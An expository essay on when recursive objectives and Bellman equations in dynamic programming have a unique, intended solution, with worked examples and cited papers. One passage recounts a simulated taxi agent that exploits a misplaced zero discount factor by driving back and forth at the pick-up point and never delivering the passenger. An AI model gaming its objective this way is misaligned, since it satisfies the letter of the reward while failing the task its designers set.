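# Whether Recursively Defined Objectives and Value Functions Have a Determinate Meaning

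## Recursive definitions and the values they are meant to fix

A recursive objective defines the value of a situation in terms of the value of the situations that follow it. Such definitions are standard in dynamic programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with sequences of decisions, and economists, control engineers and AI researchers all use them. Each definition is an equation with the same unknown on both sides, and such an equation can have one solution, several, or none. Anyone who writes a recursive objective therefore still has to show that it determines a value and that this value is the intended one.

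### Agents, rewards and values

At each step, an agent (a person, a firm, a program) observes a state, a description of everything relevant to the choice, and picks an action. The action brings a numerical reward and moves the world to the next state, possibly at random. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The value of a state under a policy is the worth of everything that follows when the agent starts there and keeps to the policy. A value function gives this value for every state.

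Worth usually means the expected sum of rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. A sum like this has a recursive structure: the immediate reward comes first, and the remainder is the value of the next state, one step late. For a fixed policy π this gives

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′)

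where r is the reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. This is a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For an agent that always takes the best action, the equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

An agent that knows v can choose an action with the largest bracketed quantity. Its policy is then greedy with respect to v.

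The right-hand side of the equation defines an operator T that takes any candidate value function and returns another. A solution of the equation is a fixed point of T, a function v with Tv = v.

### When the recursion comes to an end

Some recursive definitions clearly fix a value. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski 2024) begins with a worker who looks for a job over two or three periods. Each period she receives a wage offer. She can accept it and earn that wage for the rest of her working life, or reject it, collect unemployment compensation and wait. Suppose, for illustration, that compensation is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and offers are 8 or 20 with equal probability.

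In the last period there is no future to consider, so an unemployed worker takes the larger of the wage and the compensation, which is 10 if the offer is 8 and 20 if the offer is 20. One period earlier, rejection is worth 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5. Acceptance is worth 1.9 times the wage, which is 15.2 for the low offer and 38 for the high one, so she turns down 8 and takes 20. The two values are therefore 23.5 and 38. One period before that, rejection is worth 10 + 0.9 × 30.75, or about 37.7, and acceptance is worth 2.71 times the wage, or about 21.7 for the low offer and 54.2 for the high one. At each step, she uses only values that she has already calculated.

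A recursive definition is well-founded if every chain of references ends at a base case, so its values can be computed without solving an equation. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines values this way for runs that reach a terminal state. An empty list of rewards has value 0, and any other list has the value of its first reward plus γ times the value of the rest. The same recursion works for more than sums. For example, replacing addition with the maximum and the base value 0 with −∞ gives the largest discounted reward in the run.

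With an infinite horizon, the recursion has no base case. A world with a single state shows when this matters. An agent acts there for n steps, and the end is assigned a terminal value b. If the reward is 1 per step and γ = 1/2, the terminal value contributes b/2ⁿ to the value at the start, which is less than a thousandth of b after ten steps. This contribution approaches zero as n grows, so the recursion can fix the value without a base case. If the reward is 0 and γ = 1, the value at the start is exactly b for every n, so only the base case fixes it.

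### Five equations in one unknown

With one state and one action, a value function is a single number and the Bellman equation becomes v = r + γv. According to Sargent and Stachurski, an equation of the form u = au + b has the solution b/(1 − a), which equals the series b + ab + a²b + … when a lies strictly between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the formula and the series no longer agree. The table applies the Bellman equation to five cases, first allowing v to be any real number and then any number from 0 up to and including infinity.

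| Equation | Real solutions | Solutions from 0 to ∞ | The sum it abbreviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 + v/2 | 2 | 2 and ∞ | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 |
| v = v | every number | every candidate | 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0 |
| v = v + 1 | none | ∞ | 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞ |
| v = 1 − v | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which never settles |
| v = 1 + 1.1v | −10 | ∞ | 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + … = ∞ |

We need to check separately whether a recursive equation has a solution, whether it has only one, and whether the intended value is a solution. Among the real numbers, v = 1 + v/2 passes all three checks. The equation v = v describes an agent that receives nothing and does not discount. The intended value, 0, is a solution, but so is every other real number. The equation v = v + 1 has no real solution. Infinity is a solution if infinite values are allowed, and it equals the sum of the agent's rewards.

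Whether the equation v = 1 − v has a solution depends on what values v can take. If v can be any real number, the solution is 1/2. But if v records a yes-or-no judgement, 1 if the plan is good and 0 if it is not, there is no solution, because substituting 0 on the right gives 1 on the left, and substituting 1 gives 0.

The last line is the most misleading. The equation v = 1 + 1.1v has exactly one real solution, −10, but this is not the value of the objective it is meant to describe. If an agent collects 1 at every step and gives each reward a tenth more weight than the one before, the sum grows without bound. *Coase Meets Bellman* (2019) studies an agent that minimises losses under a discount factor above 1, and finds that repeatedly applying the operator to an arbitrary bounded continuous function typically diverges. Solving the Bellman equation is not enough there either, because the equation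 omits the requirement that the agent's actions add up to the whole task. A separate argument is needed to link its solution to the original problem.

The set of candidates matters just as much in larger problems. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (2020) contains a Bellman equation with the solution v(x) = r/βˣ for every real number r, where β lies between 0 and 1. These functions all satisfy v(x) = βv(x + 1), which describes an agent that moves from position x to position x + 1 for no reward. With β = 1/2 and r = 1, the values are 1, 2, 4, 8, .... Each position is worth something only because the next is worth twice as much, and no reward ever arrives. The true value is 0 everywhere, which is the only bounded solution. A discount factor below 1 therefore guarantees a unique solution only if the candidates are also suitably limited.

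### Derived and defining recursions

How much a surplus of solutions matters depends on how the recursion came about. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, start without any recursion. They assign a return to each complete course of events, and define the value of a history as an aggregate, such as the expectation, of the return still to come. The Bellman equation then appears as a theorem with three conditions:

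- The probabilities of what happens next depend on the past only through a summary that the agent can update step by step.
- The return splits into a one-step part and the return of the rest.
- The aggregate respects both of these decompositions.

For expectations and addition, the theorem reduces to the ordinary equation above. This is a derived recursion, meaning an equation proved about a value that was already defined.

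If a recursion derived from a definition of value has several solutions, that definition still determines which one is correct. The difficulty is computational, because a program that searches for fixed points may return a different solution. For example, a stream of zero rewards has value 0, but 7 also satisfies the equation derived from it, v = v.

An agent can wait at no cost, or pay 1 and finish. Its lowest total cost J satisfies J = min(J, 1), and every number from 0 to 1 is a solution. The lowest cost is 0 if the agent may wait forever and 1 if it must finish. The numbers in between are not the cost of any policy. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) reports that in deterministic problems generally, every solution within the class of functions it considers lies between the optimal cost and a second, larger solution. It also describes the full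 set of solutions as an open question, even for linear systems with quadratic costs. But we can identify the intended solution without knowing all the others, once we specify whether the agent may wait forever.

When a recursive equation is the only definition of a value, no separate definition establishes that the value exists. Sargent and Stachurski's main example is risk-sensitive preference, which replaces the expected value of the next state with (1/θ) ln E[exp(θv(s′))], where E is the expectation and θ is a non-zero number. A negative θ marks down uncertain prospects. The resulting equation does not reduce to a neat sum over rewards. Sargent and Stachurski therefore put "defining" in scare quotes when they say that it defines lifetime utility, and they use v = v + 1 to show that a recursive equation may have no solution. They add that multiple solutions would make the model's predictions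 ambiguous, and they regard the specification as incorrectly formulated until someone has proved that a solution exists and is unique. Risk-sensitive preferences do have a unique solution when there are finitely many states and the discount factor is below 1.

A reader cannot tell from an equation's form which kind it is. Sargent and Stachurski also start from the ordinary discounted equation, without using the sum, and recover the same values that the sum gives. One theory can also include both kinds. Their general framework assigns an operator to each policy and treats the operator's fixed point as the policy's lifetime value. They call a problem well-posed when every policy's operator has exactly one fixed point. A problem can fail this test when a policy loops between two places. If the step from x to y costs 3 and the step back costs 4, then v(x) = 3 + v(y) and v(y) = 4 + v(x), so v(x)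 = 7 + v(x), which no finite number satisfies.

So far the recursion has served as a definition. Optimality is then defined by comparing policies. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026), which works with costs, calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a lower lifetime cost in any state. It defines the value function as the greatest lower bound of all the lifetime costs, where such a bound exists. The bound can exist even when no policy attains it. Whether the value function solves the Bellman equation for the best action, and is its only solution, must then be proved.

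### Order and the Knaster–Tarski theorem

One way to give a recursion with several solutions a definite meaning is to order the candidates. Say that v ≤ w if v(s) ≤ w(s) in every state s. Some pairs are incomparable, such as (1, 3) and (2, 2) when there are two states, but these still have a least upper bound, (2, 3), and a greatest lower bound, (1, 2). An ordered set is a complete lattice if every subset, finite or infinite, has both bounds. Value functions with values between two fixed limits form a complete lattice, and so do those with values from 0 to ∞. The real numbers do not, because they have no greatest element.

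An operator T is monotone if v ≤ w implies Tv ≤ Tw. Bellman operators are monotone when the discount factor is not negative, because raising the values of later states then cannot lower the value of the present state. The operator Tv = 1 − v is not monotone, because it reverses the order.

Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that the fixed points of a monotone operator from a complete lattice to itself form a complete lattice. The operator therefore has a least and a greatest fixed point. Tarski and Bronisław Knaster had proved a version for families of sets in 1927, which is why the theorem is named after both.

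The proof starts with the collection of all candidates x with x ≤ Tx. The bottom of the lattice is among them, so the collection is not empty. Let u be its least upper bound. Every x in the collection satisfies x ≤ u, so Tx ≤ Tu by monotonicity, and therefore x ≤ Tx ≤ Tu. So Tu is an upper bound of the collection, and since u is the least upper bound, u ≤ Tu. Applying T to both sides gives Tu ≤ T(Tu), which puts Tu in the collection, so Tu ≤ u. The two inequalities together give Tu = u. Every fixed point belongs to the collection and is therefore at most u, so u is the greatest fixed point. The same argument with the order reversed gives the least fixed point.

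For the operator 1 + v/2 on the numbers from 0 to 10, the values that satisfy v ≤ 1 + v/2 are those from 0 to 2. Their least upper bound is 2, which is the solution of v = 1 + v/2.

Monotonicity and completeness both matter. The operator v + 1 is monotone, but it has no fixed point on the real numbers because they have no greatest element. Adding ∞ gives it one. The two-element set {0, 1} is a complete lattice, but the operator 1 − v is not monotone on it and has no fixed point. Davis (1955) proved in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices* that, conversely, a lattice on which every monotone operator has a fixed point must be complete.

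The theorem does not guarantee a unique solution. It applies to v = v, which every candidate satisfies, and including infinity can even add solutions, as it does for v = 1 + v/2. But "the least solution" and "the greatest solution" each pick out exactly one function, so a recursive definition that specifies one of them has a determinate meaning. The theorem does not establish whether that is the meaning the author intended.

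### Rewards, costs and the direction of the order

In some of the literature the agent maximises rewards, and in some it minimises costs. Multiplying every number by −1 converts one formulation into the other without changing anything about the agent. But the maximum becomes a minimum and the order reverses, so the least fixed point becomes the greatest.

The agent that can wait at no cost or finish at a cost of 1 shows the effect. In costs, the non-negative solutions of J = min(J, 1) run from 0 to 1, and the true cost, 0, is the least. In rewards, the equation becomes w = max(w, −1), the corresponding solutions run from −1 to 0, and the true value, 0, is the greatest. A reader who applied the rule "take the least" from a text on costs would choose −1 and wrongly conclude that the agent must incur the cost of 1.

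In published examples, the true value function is sometimes the smallest of several solutions and sometimes the largest. *Exact Dynamic Programming for Positive Systems with Linear Optimal Cost* (2023) gives a problem with non-negative costs in which every vector with non-negative entries solves Bellman's equation, and the smallest gives the true value function. In the utility-maximisation example from *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, the true value function is the largest of the non-positive solutions.

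Whether the least or the greatest fixed point is the true value depends on whether the numbers are rewards or costs and on which signs they can take. When every reward is non-negative, for example, the sum builds up from 0, and the true value is the least non-negative solution. A claim that either fixed point is the right one therefore needs to state both facts.

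## Discounting and termination: when there is exactly one solution

If a recursive equation has only one solution, nobody has to choose between the least and greatest solutions. One standard way to guarantee a single solution is to combine bounded rewards with a discount factor below 1. The other is to use a process that is certain to end. Both make the distant future count for less and less.

### Why discounting leaves one solution

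Suppose that every reward lies between −M and M and that γ is below 1. Define the distance between two bounded value functions v and w as the largest gap between them in any state:

‖v − w‖ = sup over s of |v(s) − w(s)|

Here sup is the least upper bound, which replaces the maximum when there are infinitely many states.

Take a fixed policy first. Its operator T adds the same reward to both candidates, so the reward cancels in the difference Tv − Tw. What remains in each state is γ times a weighted average of the gaps at the next states, and an average cannot exceed the largest gap. Taking the best action instead changes little. If two lists of numbers differ by at most d entry by entry, their largest entries also differ by at most d. In both cases

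‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖

so T is a contraction.

Suppose v and w are both bounded solutions. Then Tv = v and Tw = w, so ‖v − w‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖. A finite non-negative number can be at most 0.9 times itself only if it is 0, so v = w.

This leaves open whether a solution exists. Applying T repeatedly to any bounded function v₀ gives a sequence v₁, v₂ and so on. If the first step covers a distance d, the second covers at most γd, the third at most γ²d, and all the steps after step m add up to at most γᵐd/(1 − γ). The sequence therefore converges to a bounded function v. Since T never increases distances, Tvₖ converges to Tv. But Tvₖ is vₖ₊₁, which converges to v, so Tv = v and v is a fixed point. The distance from vₖ to v is at most γᵏ times the distance from v₀ to v.

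This is Banach's contraction mapping theorem applied to the Bellman operator. Sargent and Stachurski prove the theorem in the same stages for finitely many states. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) covers general state spaces and shows, under mild conditions, that the value function is the only solution in a suitable class of bounded functions. The intended value, the expected discounted sum of rewards, satisfies the equation and lies between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ), so it is the only bounded solution.

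Discounting does not have to shrink the gap between two values by the same factor for every gap. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* replaces γv with a discount function δ(v), and requires only that the gap between two discounted values be at most some function of the original gap that is always smaller than that gap. For example, let δ(v) = v/(1 + v) for non-negative v. This cuts a future value of 1 by half but a future value of 0.01 by only about 1%, so no single factor below 1 works for every gap. With a reward of 1 per step, the equation v = 1 + v/(1 + v) still has exactly one non-negative solution, about 1.62. Banach's theorem does not apply to such problems, so the paper uses Janusz Matkowski's extension of it.

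### Two states in a cycle

An agent moves from A to B and back to A forever. It earns 1 whenever it leaves A and 0 whenever it leaves B. With a discount factor of 0.9,

v(A) = 1 + 0.9 v(B) and v(B) = 0.9 v(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(A) = 1 + 0.81 v(A), so v(A) = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and v(B) is about 4.74. The table shows the results of applying the operator repeatedly from two different starting points.

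| Rounds | From 0: v(A), v(B) | From 100: v(A), v(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 91, 90 |
| 10 | 3.43, 3.09 | 38.30, 37.95 |
| 50 | 5.24, 4.71 | 5.75, 5.23 |
| 100 | 5.26, 4.74 | 5.27, 4.74 |

A poor starting guess slows convergence but doesn't change the solution. Starting from 0, the values take 60 rounds to come within 0.01 of the solution, and starting from 100, they take 87.

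Without discounting, the equations become v(A) = 1 + v(B) and v(B) = v(A). Together they give v(A) = 1 + v(A), which has no finite solution. The agent collects a reward of 1 on every second step, so its total grows without limit.

Changing the reward for leaving B from 0 to −1, still without discounting, gives the equations v(A) = 1 + v(B) and v(B) = −1 + v(A). Both require v(A) to exceed v(B) by 1, so every pair (c, c − 1) is a solution. The running sum of rewards from A is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, so it does not converge to any value of c. Iteration from (0, 0) gives (1, −1), then (0, 0) again.

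Letting a discount factor γ approach 1 from below would pick out one point on this line. The discounted values are 1/(1 + γ) for A and −1/(1 + γ) for B, which approach 1/2 and −1/2. But the undiscounted equation does not contain this convention for valuing a sum that does not converge.

The Bellman equation can even be false for the value it is supposed to describe when that value comes from sums that do not converge. Bertsekas (2015), in *Regular Policies in Stochastic Optimal Control and Abstract Dynamic Programming*, defines a policy's cost as the upper limit of the expected running total of its costs, roughly the highest level to which that total keeps returning. In his example, chance sends the agent down one of two endless paths. Suppose the running total is 1, −1, 1, −1, ... on the first path and −1, 1, −1, 1, ... on the second. Each path has a cost of 1, so the Bellman equation gives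 a cost of 1 for choosing between them with a fair coin. But the expected running total is 0 at every step, so the actual cost is 0. In Bertsekas's problem, repeatedly applying the operator fails to reach the optimal cost, whatever the starting point.

### Solutions that grow as fast as discounting shrinks them

The proof of uniqueness works only if the distance between the two solutions is finite. In the earlier chain of positions, an agent moves forward forever without reward, so the true value is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation is V(n) = 0.9 V(n + 1), and V(n) = c × 0.9⁻ⁿ solves it for every number c. With c = 1, the value is 1 at position 0, about 2.9 at position 10 and about 37,600 at position 100. Any two of these solutions are infinitely far apart, so they satisfy the proof's inequality, that the distance is at most 0.9 times itself, without being equal.

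Unrolling the equation shows where the spurious value comes from. For a fixed policy, substituting the equation into itself n times gives

v(s) = expected discounted reward over the first n steps + γⁿ E[v(sₙ)]

where sₙ is the state after n steps. If the discounted rewards add up to a finite sum, a solution equals that sum exactly when the last term, the remainder, approaches zero. A bounded v guarantees this when γ is below 1. On the chain, the remainder seen from position 0 is 0.9ⁿ × c × 0.9⁻ⁿ, which is c for every n. Discounting removes a tenth of the value at each step and the solution puts it back.

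Requiring boundedness is sometimes too strict, because the true value may be unbounded. Suppose the agent earns n at position n. The expected sum is then V(n) = 10n + 90, which grows without limit but much more slowly than 0.9⁻ⁿ. The usual remedy is to divide every gap by a weight that grows with n before taking the largest. With the weight 1.05ⁿ, one application of the operator shrinks the weighted distance to at most 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 of its previous size. The contraction argument then works again for functions that grow no faster than the weight. This class includes 10n + 90 and excludes c × 0.9⁻ⁿ for every nonzero c. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* uses a weight of this kind, and notes that with ordinary discounting one can instead rewrite the problem as an equivalent one with bounded rewards.

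No such restriction helps if the intended value is infinite in places. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) studies values that measure how much an agent visits each possible goal, and these sometimes have infinite total mass. The paper therefore selects the smallest solution instead of the bounded one.

### Certain termination

Termination can make the remainder vanish without discounting. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and after each step the process ends with probability 0.1. The agent's expected total reward v then satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10. The same equation holds for a process that never ends and has a discount factor of 0.9, which is why a discount factor can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step.

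The general argument uses the same unrolling with γ = 1. The value is 0 once the process has ended, so only runs that are still going contribute to the remainder. The remainder's size is at most the largest absolute value in v times the probability that the process has not ended after n steps. If there are finitely many states and the process is certain to end from each of them under a given policy, this probability approaches zero as n grows, and the policy's equation has exactly one finite solution.

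However, someone has to set the final value to 0 by hand. Programs often represent the end as an extra state that the agent never leaves and where it earns nothing. Without discounting, the equation for that state is v(end) = v(end), which any number satisfies. If v(end) = 7, the equation for the agent above becomes v = 1 + 0.9v + 0.1 × 7, and its solution rises from 10 to 17.

*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) finds this gap in a larger setting. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for requirements such as "visit the charging station again and again", and the paper studies a way of turning them into rewards. Some groups of states are ones that the agent cannot leave and where it can never meet the requirement. If the discount factor in such a group is 1, the equation holds there whatever value the states share. The paper proves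 that the equation determines the value function if and only if the discount factor is below 1 or the solution is zero throughout these groups. If the solution isn't zero there, a greedy policy can send the agent into a dead end, for example when the dead end has the value 5 and the charging station has the value 1.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) avoids the extra state by letting the discount factor depend on the transition. A transition that ends the task has a discount factor of 0, so the value of the state it leads to is multiplied by 0. In the paper's example, an agent moves along three states and receives a reward of −1 per step. The task ends when the agent moves right from the third state, which returns it to the first with a discount factor of 0. If the agent always moves right, the states have values of −3, −2 and −1, and the next attempt does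 not affect them.

The zero has to belong to the transition. If it belonged to the first state, it would also apply when the agent stepped left from the second state, and that step would be worth −1. The correct value is −4 if the agent moves right from then on, because the agent still has three steps to go after stepping left.

A simulated taxi in the same paper shows that an objective with a unique solution can still be the wrong one if a zero discount factor is misplaced. The taxi must collect a passenger and deliver her, and is penalized for every step and turn. When White set the factor to zero whenever the taxi was at the pick-up point with the passenger on board, the taxi collected her, drove one square away, and went back and forth indefinitely. Each return to the pick-up point cut off all later penalties, so going back scored better than driving to the destination. With the zero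 on the pick-up action instead, the taxi delivered the passenger for a total reward of −8, but without accounting for the direction it would need to face after the pick-up. A factor of 0.1 on that action gave the best route, with a total reward of −7.7.

When the agent can choose its actions, being able to end the process does not guarantee exactly one solution. Bertsekas describes the results for finite-state problems with a termination state as almost as strong as those for discounted problems, but only under favourable assumptions. He traces many of the failures to policies that go round a loop at no cost. The earlier agent, which could wait at no cost or finish at a cost of 1, has such a loop. If iteration starts from a cost of 1 or more, it settles at 1, although waiting forever costs 0. One later remedy is to allow only policies that terminate.

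With infinitely many states, the equation can have more than one solution even when there are no choices to make. If the endless chain has no discounting but ends with probability 0.1 at every step, the equation is still V(n) = 0.9 V(n + 1), so all the spurious solutions return, although the process is certain to end. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* also contains an example with one action in each state and infinitely many solutions above the true cost. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2020) analyses a gambler who stakes part of her fortune on each toss of a coin until she reaches a target or is ruined. Her value is the probability of reaching the target. With a discount factor below 1, the optimal value function is the only solution. Without discounting, there are other solutions, because she can always place a bet too small to end the game. Any constant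 C of at least 1 then works as the value of every fortune between ruin and the target, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The spectral radius

For a fixed policy, discounting and termination are two cases of one condition. The equation has the form v = r + Av, where each entry of the matrix A is the probability of moving from one state to another multiplied by the discount factor for that move. Substituting the equation into itself n − 1 times gives v = r + Ar + ... + Aⁿ⁻¹r + Aⁿv. With finitely many states, the last term goes to zero as n grows, for every v, exactly when the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. The equation then has exactly one solution, which is the sum of the series r + Ar + A²r + .... Sargent and Stachurski call this result the Neumann series lemma.

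Constant discounting multiplies a matrix of probabilities by γ, giving a matrix with spectral radius γ. When termination is certain, the matrix leaves out the probability of terminating, so its powers converge to zero. The condition also allows some discount factors above 1. For example, if the factor in the cycle between A and B is 1.2 from A to B and 0.5 from B to A, one step can increase the distance between two candidate solutions, but a full circuit multiplies it by 0.6. The spectral radius is √0.6, about 0.77, and the unique solution is v(A) = 2.5 and v(B) = 1.25.

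The undiscounted cycle has eigenvalues 1 and −1. When an eigenvalue is 1, the equation has either no solution or infinitely many, depending on the rewards. The rewards (1, 0) gave no solution, and (1, −1) gave infinitely many. A linear equation with an eigenvalue above 1 may still have a single solution, as v = 1 + 1.1v does, but that solution need not equal the sum of rewards.

With a maximum over actions, the operator is no longer linear. Toda (2021), in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, handles this by measuring the difference between two candidates with a list of distances instead of a single number. Suppose two candidates differ by at most d₁ in A and d₂ in B. After one application of the operator with the factors above, they differ by at most 1.2d₂ in A and 0.5d₁ in B. A non-negative matrix maps the old bounds to the new ones, and if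 its spectral radius is below 1, applying the operator repeatedly drives every distance to zero. Toda applies the method to asset prices and to savings with an uncertain rate of return, where the discount factor is itself random. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) combines the method with a growing weight to obtain a unique solution for unbounded rewards under weaker conditions than earlier methods.

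### Predictions whose targets are other predictions

The same mathematics applies when the agent only predicts and nothing is good or bad for it. A general value function is defined by a policy, which is the behaviour the prediction assumes, a cumulant, which is the signal to add up, and a continuation, which is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. *General Value Function Networks* (Schlegel, White and colleagues, 2018) uses such predictions as the internal memory of a neural network. In one of its test worlds, an agent is in a room with coloured walls and sees a colour only when it is directly in front of a wall. One possible prediction is whether the agent would see red if it went forward until it reached a wall. The cumulant is 1 when the agent sees red and 0 otherwise, and the continuation is 1 until the wall and 0 there. The value is then 1 if the agent faces the red wall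 and 0 otherwise.

In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) predict how many cycles a machine will run before it fails and the probability of each type of failure. Each prediction has its own Bellman equation that doesn't refer to the others, so each can be checked separately. The undiscounted count of cycles needs a finite expected time to failure, which is a stronger condition than certain failure. For example, if a machine of age k survives its next cycle with probability k/(k + 1), a machine of age 1 is still running after n cycles with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability approaches zero, so the machine is certain to fail eventually, but the expected number of cycles is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite.

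In a network, one prediction can be the cumulant of another. For example, the agent might ask what its prediction about the red wall would be after a left turn. The policy for this question is to turn left, the cumulant is the red-wall prediction at the next step, and the continuation is 0. A chain of such questions is well-founded as long as every continuation is 0 and no question leads back to itself.

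For the general case, Schlegel and colleagues stack all the predictions into one long list and define a joint operator, which updates prediction j by

Vⱼ ← Cⱼ(V) + PⱼVⱼ

Here Pⱼ contains the transition probabilities multiplied by the continuation, and the expected cumulant Cⱼ may depend on other predictions in the list. They prove that iteration converges to a unique fixed point under three assumptions:

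- No chain of references between different predictions forms a cycle.
- Each cumulant that uses other predictions is a weighted sum of their values at the next step.
- Each Pⱼ shrinks distances by a factor below 1.

The proof works through the network in order. Predictions whose cumulants come straight from observation have ordinary Bellman equations, each with one solution. These solutions are then fixed signals for the predictions that use them, so those predictions also have one solution each, and so on through the network. Because there are no cycles, the joint matrix is block-triangular and its eigenvalues are those of the separate Pⱼ. A spectral radius below 1 for each Pⱼ is therefore enough. This weaker form of the third assumption covers the question about the red wall, where the continuation stays at 1 until the agent reaches the wall, so a single step may not shrink anything.

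Schlegel and colleagues illustrate the effect of a cycle with two predictions that are each other's cumulant, in a world with two states and a continuation of 0.95. If every value starts at 1, each update multiplies it by 1.95, and after ten rounds it is about 795. The updates do not converge to the equation's only solution, which is 0 everywhere. That solution is unique because no eigenvalue of the joint matrix equals 1.

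They call the absence of cycles necessary, but their example only shows that some cycles diverge. If each prediction entered the other with a weight of 0.05 and the continuation were 0.9, the spectral radius would be 0.95, and the network would have a unique fixed point that iteration reaches from any starting point. If the continuation were 0.95 instead, the weight and the continuation would sum to 1. Both predictions could then equal any constant c, since c = 0.05c + 0.95c, even though neither would be based on any observation. If one of the two also received a signal of 1 at every step, no finite solution would exist.

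## Least fixed points: counting only what is reached in finitely many steps

Without discounting or certain termination, a recursive equation may have many solutions. When no reward is negative, the least solution is the limit reached by assigning 0 to every state and applying the operator repeatedly. After one round, the values include what the agent can obtain in one step, after two rounds what it can obtain in two steps, and so on. The limit counts exactly what the agent obtains within some finite number of steps.

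Suppose an agent can either wait or make its only attempt at a goal, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Let V be its highest possible probability of reaching the goal. The attempt is worth 0.5, and waiting is worth V because it leaves the agent where it was, so

V = max(V, 0.5)

Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves this equation, but the agent has only one attempt, so its true chance of success cannot exceed 0.5. Iteration from 0 reaches 0.5 in one round and stays there. Iteration from 0.8 stays at 0.8, because each round assigns waiting the value the state already has.

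### Kleene's theorem

Let v₀ be the function that is 0 everywhere, and let vₙ₊₁ = Tvₙ. Since no value is negative, v₀ ≤ v₁. A monotone operator preserves this order, so v₁ ≤ v₂, v₂ ≤ v₃ and so on, and the values rise to a limit v, which may be infinite in some states. Any fixed point w satisfies v₀ ≤ w, so v₁ = Tv₀ ≤ Tw = w. Repeating this step shows that vₙ ≤ w for every n, so v ≤ w too. If v is itself a fixed point, it is therefore the least one.

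The limit v is a fixed point if T is continuous, meaning that applying T to the limit of a rising sequence gives the same result as applying T to each member and then taking the limit. Tv is then the limit of Tvₙ = vₙ₊₁, which is v. This is Kleene's fixed point theorem. The Knaster–Tarski theorem needs only monotonicity, but it does not provide a way to approach the least fixed point.

Continuity can fail when an agent that minimises costs has infinitely many actions. Suppose it must choose a whole number n, wait n steps and then incur a cost of 1. Its lowest possible cost is 1. But after k rounds, the calculation does not yet include costs more than k steps ahead, so a long enough delay still appears to cost 0. Every iterate therefore gives the initial choice a cost of 0, and so does their limit. But the limit gives each delay a cost of 1, so applying the operator once more raises the cost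 of the initial choice to 1. The limit is therefore not a fixed point. If the agent could delay by at most 100 steps, the iteration would reach the correct cost after about 100 rounds.

### Total rewards and costs

Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, prove that Bellman operators are continuous under these assumptions:

- There are finitely or countably many states.
- There are finitely many actions, and at least one is available in each state.
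- Each action has finitely many possible next states.
- Rewards are non-negative and may be infinite.

The paper defines a policy's total reward as the limit of its expected reward over n steps as n grows. Its main theorem is that the lowest total reward over all policies is the least fixed point of the operator with a minimum over actions, and the highest is the least fixed point of the operator with a maximum. So when costs and rewards are non-negative, the least fixed point is the correct value both for an agent that minimises costs and for one that maximises rewards.

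For the maximum, the argument is that the iterates give the highest expected reward over 1, 2, 3, ... steps, and we can take the highest value over policies and over numbers of steps in either order with the same result.

The minimum needs more care, because a policy with a low cost over ten steps may have a high cost over a hundred. Let v be the least fixed point, and let a policy choose an action that attains the minimum in each state. Then v also solves the equation for that policy alone. The policy's total cost is the least solution of that equation, so it is at most v. It is also at least v, because no policy can have a total cost below the n-step minimum for any n, and these minima rise to v. The policy's total cost is therefore exactly v.

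There may be no policy that achieves the maximum total reward. Batz and colleagues give an example in which a prize grows by 1 with each step the agent waits to claim it. The maximum is infinite, but an agent that claims the prize gets a finite amount and one that waits forever gets nothing. An agent that knows the correct value may therefore still not choose the right action.

Another of their examples shows that a small cost can greatly change the least solution. An agent starts at position 0. At position i, it can pay r to move to position i + 1, or it can toss a fair coin. On heads it pays i + 1 and stops, and on tails it moves to position i + 1 for free. If r = 0, the agent can keep moving forever for free, so the lowest cost is 0. If r is positive, however small, moving forever costs an infinite amount. The best policy is then to toss the coin every time, with an expected cost of 1/2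 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + ... = 2.

Earlier versions of the theorem excluded infinite rewards and infinite expected totals. Batz and colleagues wanted to apply it to randomized programs, whose expected running times can be infinite.

The probability of reaching a goal is a special case of total reward, in which the agent receives 1 when it first reaches the goal and then moves to a final state with no further reward. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose agents that pursue goals in this form instead of maximising rewards. An agent's chance of completing its task is its chance of doing so now, plus its chance of doing so from the next state multiplied by the chance that it has neither succeeded nor broken a constraint. For a single course of events, they derive this recursion from a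 sum over all finite completion times, and this sum determines which solution of the recursion is correct.

### End components

The waiting state, together with the action "wait", is a simple end component. An end component consists of a set of states and at least one permitted action in each of them. The permitted actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. An agent in an end component can therefore stay there forever, but it may also have other actions that lead out. In the example, the attempt is such an exit.

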